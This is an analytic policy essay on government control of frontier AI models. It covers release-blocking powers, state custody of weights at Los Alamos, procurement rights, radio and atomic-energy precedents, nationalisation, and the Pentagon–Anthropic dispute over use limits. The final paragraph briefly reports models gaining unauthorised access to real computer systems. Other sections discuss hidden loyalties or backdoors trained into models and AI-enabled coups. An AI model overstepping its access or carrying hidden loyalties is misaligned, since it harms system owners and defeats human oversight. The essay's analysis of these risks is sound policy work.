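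| Anthropic's October draft bill | A judge, at Commerce's request | Proof of an imminent risk above the thresholds | The developer can contest the case before the judge rules |
| Just Security's pause power | A regulator | Its own tests before release, against a fixed threshold | Not specified |
| Center for American Progress' temporary power | The president | Not specified, but subject to disclosure | The courts, and perhaps Congress |
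| EU AI Act, Article 93 (already law) | The European Commission | Normally an evaluation that finds a serious systemic risk | The EU's courts |

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the main check should come at release. She told Axios that developers badly want to launch quickly, so any test that delays a launch will come under pressure to finish early. A model can also leak, or staff can misuse it, before it goes on sale. She proposes that officials assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Unlike most of the other proposals, hers addresses the danger from models that a developer uses only internally, which a power to block release would not cover.

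On the facts now public, the June order would probably have failed the test in Anthropic's October bill. Commerce would have had to show a judge that a narrow gap in Fable 5's safeguards threatened imminent mass harm, even though weaker models on sale could find the same flaws. A company that has just lost its main product for 18 days understandably wants that protection, and it also has a commercial interest in getting it. But the new procedure would protect a developer only if Congress also limited Commerce's existing power under export-control law. Otherwise, Commerce could send another letter without going to a judge.

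## State custody of the weights and state ownership

Throughout the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic kept both the weights and its rights in the model. A government can take either one without the other. A government with custody holds a copy of the weights, but the developer still owns the model and sells it to other customers. A government with ownership has a legal claim on the model or the company but may not have a copy of the weights. For example, the US government's 10% stake in Intel gave it no board seat and no right to the chipmaker's internal information.

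### What changes when the weights move

If a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets around its model's safeguards, it can add a filter to its own service for every customer the same day. A copy on a government network with no internet connection keeps the flaw until someone carries in a new version and officials have tested and accepted it. The developer may also never hear about flaws that only the government has found, because error reports stay on the network unless officials pass them on.

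A government that holds the weights gains secrecy and continuity, because the developer cannot read its questions and the model keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. Security staff can still log what users type, but they work for the same institution whose conduct the logs record.

Custody does not make the government independent for long, because models quickly become outdated. An agency that wants the next version must return to the developer, which can set new terms. The agency can also switch to a competitor. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

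Each additional copy also gives thieves another target. An isolated network is hard to attack from outside and may be better guarded than a company's servers, but insiders can still steal from it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, passed their design to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy. If someone stole a model from a government network, the developer would bear much of the loss despite having had no say in how the network was secured.

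### Los Alamos, 2025

The best-documented case of custody is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, the newest supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned from the start to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the country's two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox dates the move to the classified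 network to August, while the laboratory's announcement of 28 August gives the date only as "earlier this year".

The public terms come mainly from OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). For work on nuclear security, the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. OpenAI could learn something from these researchers about how the laboratories use the model, even though it cannot monitor the machine. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI can veto a use, whether the laboratory may fine-tune or copy the weights, or what happens to the weights when the agreement ends.

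Those gaps matter because the uses vary widely. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. The laboratory listed studies of plutonium aging and protection against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI could also help improve the weapons, for example by making components cheaper and easier to manufacture. Some of these improvements would make the weapons safer to handle, but they go beyond what OpenAI's announcement described. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI's reviewers considered them.

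Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputers, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on" the model. The laboratory also showed that it controlled the Venado supercomputer when it moved the machine to the classified network, cutting off several unclassified research projects.

Custody can be expensive too, because a government needs computers that can run the model. A supercomputer at Los Alamos can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now lasts three to five years. A country without such machines might have to run its copy on an American cloud company's computers, which would remove much of the reason for holding one.

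In a more recent case, it isn't clear who holds the weights. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing an anonymously sourced *Financial Times* report, describes about six Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence. The engineers might learn things about its use that remote monitoring would not show, but only what the agency lets them see. The report does not establish whether the NSA uses Mythos to attack foreign networks.

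### The Pentagon's guidance on rights in AI systems

Possessing weights does not by itself give a government the legal right to alter them. Under ordinary American procurement rules, that right depends heavily on who paid for the software's development. The government gets very broad rights in software developed entirely at its expense and much narrower rights in software developed at a company's expense. It usually buys commercial software on the same licence as other customers. The leading frontier models were developed with private money, so the Pentagon has to negotiate for any rights beyond that licence.

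The Pentagon has often regretted not bargaining for more technical data when buying equipment. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined aircraft and vehicles for which the armed forces had not bought the data they needed. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots in an emergency, but some suppliers refused to provide the data. Trope traces the Pentagon's current approach to AI partly to this experience.

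In August 2025 the Pentagon published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a guide for officials who plan and negotiate its AI contracts. It tells them to consider whether they will need to keep a system running without its original supplier, move it to other equipment, share it with allies or let another company modify it. If they expect to retrain a model, they should plan how to secure rights to its weights, training data and documentation.

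Trope counts nine references to retraining in the guide's 15 pages, but the guide leaves open whether the developer, the Pentagon or a competing contractor would do it. The guide also notes that weights determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior", which goes further than restoring lost accuracy. In Trope's example, someone with the right to retrain an aerial reconnaissance model could adapt it to choose targets for an armed drone, even if its developer had agreed only to reconnaissance.

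The guide does not entitle the Pentagon to any developer's weights. It supplements an April 2025 handbook, which *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* (2025) describes as offering practical advice on applying existing law. The $200 million agreements of July 2025 used a type of contract that the standard procurement rules do not govern, so the rights under them depend on what each company negotiated. OpenAI's later cloud-only agreement leaves the weights with the company.

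The Pentagon has good reason to avoid depending on one supplier for decades. But if it had both custody and unrestricted retraining rights, it could remove every safeguard without the developer's help or knowledge. A usage policy would still formally bind it, but the developer could object to a breach only after learning of it.

### Radio, 1917–1920

When the US entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson closed the country's amateur radio stations and let the Navy take over the commercial ones it needed. The Radio Act of 1912 allowed this in wartime if the government compensated the owners. Private companies, including General Electric and the British-controlled American Marconi, had paid for most of the technology, although the Navy had been an important customer.

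The Navy gained control of more than 50 commercial stations and a secure link across the Atlantic. Rival companies held patents on different parts of a modern radio set, so none could lawfully build the best one. The Navy also promised to protect its suppliers from patent claims, which let them combine the parts. In 1918 Congress strengthened that protection in a forerunner of today's section 1498.

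The takeover silenced thousands of amateurs, many of whom had been experimenting with new equipment, and ended private competition for the rest of the war. The Navy also started buying stations outright, and in November 1918 it paid American Marconi about $1.45 million for 45 coastal stations and the equipment on some 330 ships.

Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels then asked Congress to make the government's control permanent. His best argument was that stations interfered with one another's signals, so a single operator could use the airwaves better than competitors could. Amateurs campaigned against the bill, and members of Congress resented that the Navy had bought the Marconi stations without asking them. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919, and the Navy returned the commercial stations on 1 March 1920.

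But naval officers did not want Britain to dominate long-distance radio, so in 1919 they persuaded General Electric not to sell its most powerful transmitters to the Marconi companies. General Electric then founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought American Marconi. RCA limited foreigners to 20% of its voting shares and let a government representative attend board meetings. The US government thus gained a strong American company in a strategic industry without buying any shares.

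### Atomic energy, 1946–1954

The government paid for the atomic bomb from the start. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or well over $30 billion in today's money. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for it, but they worked under government contracts and did not own the results.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a state monopoly. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. With narrow exceptions for research, only the commission could own plants that produced this material. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making this material or weapons.

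The act also created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. This data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher had worked it out without government help, and stayed secret until the commission released it. In 1979 officials used this rule to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. They dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

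The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government lasting control over nuclear weapons and their materials at home, and no private American company has ever owned a nuclear bomb. But the monopoly did not keep the technology from other countries. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with the help of information Klaus Fuchs had stolen from the Manhattan Project. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner in the project, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

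The government's monopoly prevented a private nuclear power industry from developing in the US in those years, because no company could own a reactor that made fissionable material. In June 1954 a Soviet reactor began supplying electricity to a public grid, and Britain was building a larger one. That August Congress let private companies own and operate reactors under licence, see some restricted data and patent civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, continued to treat nuclear information as secret by default, and owned the fuel until 1964.

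Companies were still reluctant to invest, partly because an accident could bankrupt them. Congress limited their liability in 1957, and the first full-scale plant built with private money opened in Illinois in 1960. That was 14 years after the monopoly began, although the technical difficulty of building reactors accounts for some of that time.

### Nationalising AI companies

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes hard nationalisation, in which the state seizes a company, from soft nationalisation, in which the company stays private but increasingly has to work on the state's terms. A draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. The article presents this wording as an early sign of contingency planning.

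Supporters of full nationalisation can argue that a private board should not control something that could kill thousands of people. A government that owned the leading developers could stop a dangerous project without first persuading shareholders, and could end the race among those developers to release models first. The Cairo Review suggests that Washington might move toward nationalisation after a major military crisis or a catastrophic cyberattack, or if a company trained a powerful new model without officials knowing.

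The president could not order a takeover on his own authority, as Truman learned when he seized the steel mills, so Congress would probably have to pass a law and pay the owners. Trope puts Anthropic's value at $380 billion in early 2026. Buying Anthropic alone would have cost roughly ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation.

Even then, the government might not get what it had paid for, because a developer's value lies largely in its staff, who could resign. The weights would still work but would soon fall behind those of competitors. The Cairo Review argues that China faces the same difficulty. Beijing can compel its companies to cooperate much more easily than Washington can, but a seized developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The article gives this as one reason China would probably prefer licensing,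 state contracts and control of computing power.

### A joint national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted a national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), he thinks the US government should, and inevitably will, bar private companies from this work and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. His essays also allow for a looser version, in which developers and cloud companies partner with the government.

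A single project could guard its weights as strictly as nuclear secrets. It could also spend longer on safety testing, because no American competitor would be close to overtaking it. But other governments would have good reason to see it as a weapons programme. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already regard the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims. An openly national project would strengthen that belief, and could replace a race among American companies with a faster one between states.

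Winter and Bullock make a more practical objection. They compare Aschenbrenner's scenario to a student working through the night before an exam, because the government would be organising the most complex public project in history at the last minute. They would rather the government avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on expert staff, better information and flexible legal powers, which take years to build. They concede that most of this preparation would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost, given how much is at stake. That reasoning could justify nearly any programme, but their point about preparation time is hard to dispute. It also applies to a takeover, since officials who cannot evaluate a model are unlikely to be good at running a company that builds models.

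The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, a $320 million programme, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by using AI at the national laboratories. The order that created it compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the programme is much smaller and leaves AI developers privately owned.

### A public stake

In early June 2026, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies, a much milder form of state ownership. If AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich, these stakes would give taxpayers a share of the profits without the government having to run the companies. Publicly funded research also contributed to the technology, and the public bears some of its risks.

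A small stake would add little to the government's control. In the Intel deal, the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, and a similar stake in Anthropic would not have settled the dispute over Claude. But it would have given the government a financial interest in a company whose models it tests and whose competitors it can restrict. An administration that owned part of one developer might hesitate to suspend that developer's best-selling model, and other developers would suspect favouritism.

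This kind of conflict can last for decades, as it did in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up because critics no longer trusted it to do both.

### Gradual control

The Cairo Review argues that the most likely path for the US is a series of smaller steps. First, the government learns more about models through reports and testing. It then sets conditions on releases and on who may use a model. Later, developers come to depend on defence contracts, secure government buildings and priority access to chips and electricity. They remain private companies, much like large arms manufacturers. By this account, soft nationalisation was already under way in mid-2026.

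This would require neither a huge purchase nor an emergency law, and the developers would keep their staff and private customers. The government could also reverse one step without undoing the others. The RCA case offers some support. Congress refused to let the Navy own the radio industry, but the Navy then got most of what it wanted from RCA, a friendly private company.

The problem is that nobody has to approve the arrangement as a whole. Congress debated and rejected the Navy's bill in public, but a developer can come under state control through a contract, an export letter and a secret framework that no legislature has considered together. The Cairo Review predicts that each crisis will give officials more power over releases, and warns that unpredictable decisions push foreign customers towards Chinese models whose weights they can keep. Companies that supply computing power may also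 influence decisions without holding public office, as Amazon's part in the Fable 5 suspension suggests.

### How well the nuclear analogy fits

People who favour state control often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison holds for some features and fails for others:

| Feature | Nuclear technology in 1946 | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The government had paid for almost all of it | Private investors and customers have paid for most of it |
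| Scarce materials | Uranium and plutonium, from a few sites | Advanced chips and electricity, mostly for training and large services |
| Civilian use | Almost none yet | Widespread before most military use |
| Ease of copying | Designs could be copied, but materials had to be produced | Anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly |
| Foreign rivals | No other country had a bomb | Chinese developers are close behind and publish many of their models |

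The government already owned the technology it kept control of in 1946, but it would have to take control of AI from companies that are ahead of it. "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here," Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox. Radio is a better precedent on this point, since private companies had built a working industry before the Navy took control.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because a government can limit how many a company or country buys. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison, pointing out that his company's chips also run video games and medical imaging. Huang profits from selling chips abroad, but restricting them does affect far more people than restricting plutonium. Chip controls work best before a model is trained, because running a stolen model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training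 it did.

Winter and Bullock use nuclear technology to argue both for controlling AI and for restraint in regulating it. Almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, but Winter and Bullock believe that overregulating nuclear power deprived the world of cheap, clean energy. Congress could treat nuclear power and nuclear weapons differently in 1954 because a power station and a bomb are different objects, and ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough to explode. An AI model's civilian and military abilities, however, come from the same weights. Developers can sell versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but anyone who holds the weights can remove most of the difference between the versions.

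Copying is the biggest problem for state control of the weights. Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium because the stock is short, but copying a set of weights leaves the original in place. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from such a body could count chips and visit data centres, but they could not confirm how many copies of a model exist by taking inventory.

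The US began its nuclear monopoly with no rival and lost it three years later. A state monopoly on frontier models would begin with Chinese competitors only months behind, and would bind only American companies. Supporters could answer that even a few months' lead matters if the models can break into an enemy's networks or speed up AI research, and that stricter secrecy might stop rivals from copying American methods. But secrecy failed to protect the bomb even though the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium, whereas a spy who stole a model's weights would already have a working model.

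## Who should set the limits on use: the arguments

A government that has a model, whether by contract or in its own custody, still needs rules on how its staff may use it. In the 2026 dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic each claimed the right to make the final decision on two uses. The courts decided only whether the government could lawfully exclude the company for refusing. The four arguments about who should set the limits start from different concerns: who answers to voters, who understands the model, what an enemy may have, and how much power any one group should hold.

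### Democratic authority

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic's position was "undemocratic", in the words of its chief negotiator, Emil Michael. He said no company could dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", Lawfare reports. The America First Policy Institute agrees and objects to placing national defence under "a private permission structure" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

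1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how a country uses force.

Anthropic accepts this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress never voted on the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth introduced by memorandum. The Pentagon's best reply is that voters can replace a president and Congress can overrule a defense secretary, while neither can remove a company's chief executive. Voters can't fully judge the contracts, though, because nobody has published them in full.

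2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes part of that decision itself.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions it could fly. By contrast, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that technology suppliers very often restrict how their products are used. The Pentagon had also agreed to these restrictions. The America First Policy Institute responds that a company may decline the government's business, but may not make the military dependent on its technology by becoming embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

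3. So a company that supplies the armed forces should allow every lawful use.

The strongest objection is that a government can buy elsewhere, so no single supplier has a veto over it. Rozenshtein concludes that neither side should be able to conscript the other. But in February 2026 the Pentagon could not switch quickly. Michael later recalled the moment when defence leaders saw how much they relied on Anthropic (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). By September officials expected to finish replacing Claude within weeks, which made the objection much stronger.

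Even if all three steps hold, they show only that the Pentagon is justified in refusing to buy on Anthropic's terms. Forcing the company to sell, or punishing it for declining, would need a further argument.

### The maker's knowledge

Anthropic bases its case for its limit on autonomous weapons on a developer's knowledge of its own product. Amodei told CBS News that the law had not caught up with AI and that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026).

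1. A developer knows better than its customers where its model fails.

This is true of general weaknesses, because the developer trains the model and sees it fail across many kinds of work. It is less true of military tasks, because Anthropic cannot see how the armed forces use Claude on classified networks, and officers know far more than its engineers about what a radar operator or a targeting team needs.

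2. Today's frontier models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that she thought this was the real question and expected the right place for human judgment to shift as the technology changes. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon is developing procedures to vary the amount of autonomy with the risk. Amodei concedes that better models could remove the objection, so a limit based on it needs regular review.

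3. A maker may refuse to supply a product for a use it believes to be unsafe.

The Pentagon would say that the buyer should judge whether a model is fit for battle. An army may sensibly accept a defence that fails one time in five if the alternative is no defence at all. Michael also argued that a developer's caution can be dangerous. He told CNBC that the values Anthropic trains into Claude could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. But civilians near a target are also at risk, and they have no say in the purchase. A developer that knows its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers therefore has a reason to withhold it that does not depend on military expertise.

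The Pentagon and Anthropic each have evidence that the other lacks, so it is a pity that the Pentagon did not accept Amodei's offer of joint research on reliability.

The argument doesn't apply to mass surveillance, because a model that assembles a city's location records into profiles is dangerous when it works well. Anthropic gives a separate reason for that limit: such surveillance violates fundamental rights. A developer has no special expertise in rights, but it has the ordinary right to refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong. Michael found this objection hypocritical because AI companies themselves buy databases and collect data from the internet on a huge scale. The comparison has some merit, although a developer cannot arrest or prosecute anyone based on what it collects.

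### Defence against states with capable models

Michael made a third argument on the All-In podcast, where he compared frontier models to nuclear weapons. He said China was stealing American models, and would remove their safeguards and "use them against us".

1. Hostile states have, or soon will have, highly capable models with no safeguards.

The speed at which Chinese developers match American models supports this. But if theft partly explains that speed, the theft is also a reason for caution about handing over weights.

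2. A state without the best models cannot protect its people from states that have them.

How far this is true depends on the task. A lead of a few months matters little in logistics but could matter a great deal in finding software flaws before an attacker does. The premise also applies to every state, so if it supports American demands on American developers, it also supports Britain's complaint when the White House delayed the British testing institute's access to new models.

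3. So the state must be able to use the best models on its own terms.

Lesser forms of handover may be enough. Testing access lets officials see what an enemy's model could do, and a contract lets an agency use a model to search its own networks. Under Anthropic's two exceptions, the Pentagon could still use its best model for everything else. A supporter of the argument can reply that a developer may end a contract or go bankrupt, and that a war may cut the connection to a hosted service.

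That reply is a good reason for a government to hold its own copy of a model for a few vital tasks, as Los Alamos does, but it does little to justify dropping every limit on use. For example, a foreign army's possession of a capable model is not a reason to let the government run mass surveillance of its own citizens.

### Concentration of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from a danger that the other arguments mostly leave out. It warns that AI could let a few people seize power, or keep it unlawfully, without the many helpers this has always required.

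1. People who want to seize or abuse power need many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.

In August 1991, for example, a group of Soviet leaders detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take control of the country. They failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, describes how the people who carry out orders can also check their leaders in ordinary government. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law, and unlike the president, they have little legal protection if they break it.

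2. Capable AI systems could replace many of these people and would obey.

Today's models cannot control a street or guard a prison, so a full replacement of human forces is still speculative. But a group could abuse power without replacing everyone, because much of that abuse is office work, such as picking out opponents and finding something to charge them with. O'Keefe describes a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage and information people have already given the government, such as mortgage applications, to identify possible crimes. It then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it against political opponents and leave allies alone.

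3. A small group that controlled such systems could therefore escape the check.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. An institution's leader could have AI systems personally loyal to them. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model. Or one group could have exclusive access to systems exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. One objection is that democratic governments already have a monopoly on tanks and nuclear weapons and rarely use them for coups. But thousands of people operate those weapons and can refuse orders, and AI might remove that protection.

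4. So no single group should have sole control of the most capable systems.

Sharing a dangerous ability gives more people the chance to misuse it, but it need not be shared with the public. The paper suggests giving several institutions access, so that those meant to check a leader have tools comparable to the leader's. It also proposes independent audits for hidden loyalties, and rules, binding on both developers and governments, against helping with a coup.

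This argument applies to company leaders as much as to officials. Executives can use their companies' strongest models before anyone outside does. An executive could also have a hidden loyalty trained into a model and then sell the model to an army, whose testers cannot find the loyalty by reading the weights. Michael feared something similar when he warned of backdoors in Claude. He had no evidence of a backdoor, but his worry was reasonable when applied to developers in general.

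The argument therefore supports neither side's position in the Pentagon dispute. Refusals trained into a model are one of the few substitutes for a soldier's refusal, and an agency with "any lawful use" terms and the right to retrain the model could remove them on its own. A developer that can change those refusals in secret also has unchecked power. On this view, the safest arrangement would prevent both the agency and the developer from changing the model's limits without the other, or some third body, knowing.

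### The case for legislation, and its absence

Several writers conclude that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set the rules. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set them, partly because a statute would bind every supplier and every administration, whereas if Anthropic refuses a use, the government can get a model without that limit from a competitor. Congress could specify which systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Rozenshtein also thinks that if Congress had already legislated on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military and the threat to use the Defense Production Act would never have arisen.

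Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* argues that the Pentagon should be expected to maximise its fighting ability within the law, so people who dislike what the law allows should change it. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that a company's terms of service cannot set the legal limits of war or domestic surveillance.

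In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) argues that even sensible private limits can do harm. A new board can quietly revise them, and Anthropic has already loosened its own safety policy. Its plan to sell shares to the public will add pressure to drop limits that cost money. Gantt also fears that a limit hidden in a contract removes the public pressure that might produce a law.

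Congress has done very little so far. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Hendrix that it had required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver of its safeguards for developing autonomous weapons, a requirement he called "the bare minimum". In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include robust limits in the final bill.

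Some defenders of Anthropic say that its limits are a sensible stopgap while Congress is paralysed. Gantt replies that durable protections come from public exposure. In the 1970s, for example, a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA and FBI had spied on Americans, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. But exposure can be slow, and some of that spying had gone on for decades. Gantt also fears that private limits reduce pressure for a law. The events of 2026 are partial evidence against this, because Anthropic's refusal became a national argument and Kelly's provision followed within four months. But as Gantt notes, the public learned so much only because the Pentagon fought the limits, which would otherwise have taken effect quietly.

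O'Keefe proposes a way to make Congress's inaction less damaging. Congress would pass one law banning AI from a list of easily abused government functions, possibly including criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The executive could still develop and test systems for these functions. To deploy a system, the president would send Congress its test results, a description of its safeguards, and a list of who could use it and for what purposes, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Approvals could expire after a fixed time, and a new office of technical experts would work for Congress alone.

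The main objection, which O'Keefe acknowledges, is that a gridlocked Congress might approve nothing and leave the government unable to use valuable tools. At present, if Congress does nothing, the executive can do anything that old laws happen to permit, whereas under the proposal it could not start using these tools. That default is reasonable for a system that recommends prosecutions but would be a bad one for air defence, which O'Keefe's suggested list leaves out. Congress would also still have to pass the first law, which it has so far failed to do.

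### What Americans told pollsters

Four polls taken in the weeks around the Pentagon's deadline covered these questions. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. The next day the foundation's vice president, Castro (2026), argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that Congress should step in. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) polled 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March.

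Campaign groups commissioned the other two polls, which both ran on 6–8 March. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,251 likely voters, and Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,200 adults.

| Poll | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
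| Morning Consult | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently? | 67% yes |
| Morning Consult | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or be required to give the military full access? | 53% allowed to restrict; 29% full access |
| Morning Consult | Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 45% oppose; 35% support |
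| Change Research | What should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% the company decides; 23% the two compromise; 17% the military may use any important US-made technology |
| Demand Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Demand Progress | Should it be able to compel unrestricted access to analyse citizens' personal data? | 66% no |
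| Rocco | Should decisions about lethal force in war involve "meaningful human judgment"? | 75% agree |

Support for company limits fell from 67% to 53% when Morning Consult mentioned military access as the alternative. Support was 42% in a Change Research poll that offered a compromise. When that poll asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, they preferred Anthropic by 47% to 31%. Change Research probably helped Anthropic by describing its limits as meant to prevent misuse and saying that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions". Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Voters from military families preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

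These opinions may not be firm, since 56% of respondents in Morning Consult's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, while only 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. Change Research did not list Congress among its main answers, but many people who picked "something else" wrote that Congress should set the rules. Later polls also found distrust of both sides. Most Americans doubted that the government would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News, while Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters feared large technology companies more than the government.

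The poll results count against the Pentagon's democratic argument, since more voters wanted the company to keep its limits than wanted the military to have full access. But a poll doesn't have the authority of an election, and people who like a company's current limits may not want it to have the power to set future ones.

### A missile attack with seconds to act

In early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were heading for the US and Claude could stop them. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), people familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft of its contract terms had allowed missile defence. Michael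 told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

Whichever account is right, the democratic argument is strongest here. A government with about 90 seconds to respond has no time to consult a supplier, and the decision to defend a city is plainly the government's. An officer may not have time to approve each shot either. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The developer's knowledge still matters before the system enters service. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A developer that knows its model makes similar mistakes should disclose them.

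Anthropic's offer of an exception for missile defence would resolve the case Michael posed. His broader complaint was that he could not foresee every exception for "a three-million-person department", and he had already needed another for a swarm of drones attacking a base at night. But an exception can cover a category, such as defence against incoming uncrewed weapons, without listing each scenario. The two sides would still need to agree that the commander interprets the exception during an attack and that someone else reviews the decision afterwards. A government that could not accept even that would have a good reason to buy another model.

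### An unreleased model that alone can find the flaw

Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals through a software flaw that nobody can locate. One developer has a model that could find the flaw, but has not finished testing it and does not want to release it.

The argument from defence gives the government a strong claim to the developer's help, but not necessarily to the model's weights. The developer could run the search on its own machines, perhaps with government engineers present, and give the result to the hospitals' software supplier. This would be faster than installing the model on a government network, and would keep the model with the people who know its faults. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A model that did this during an emergency could make the damage worse.

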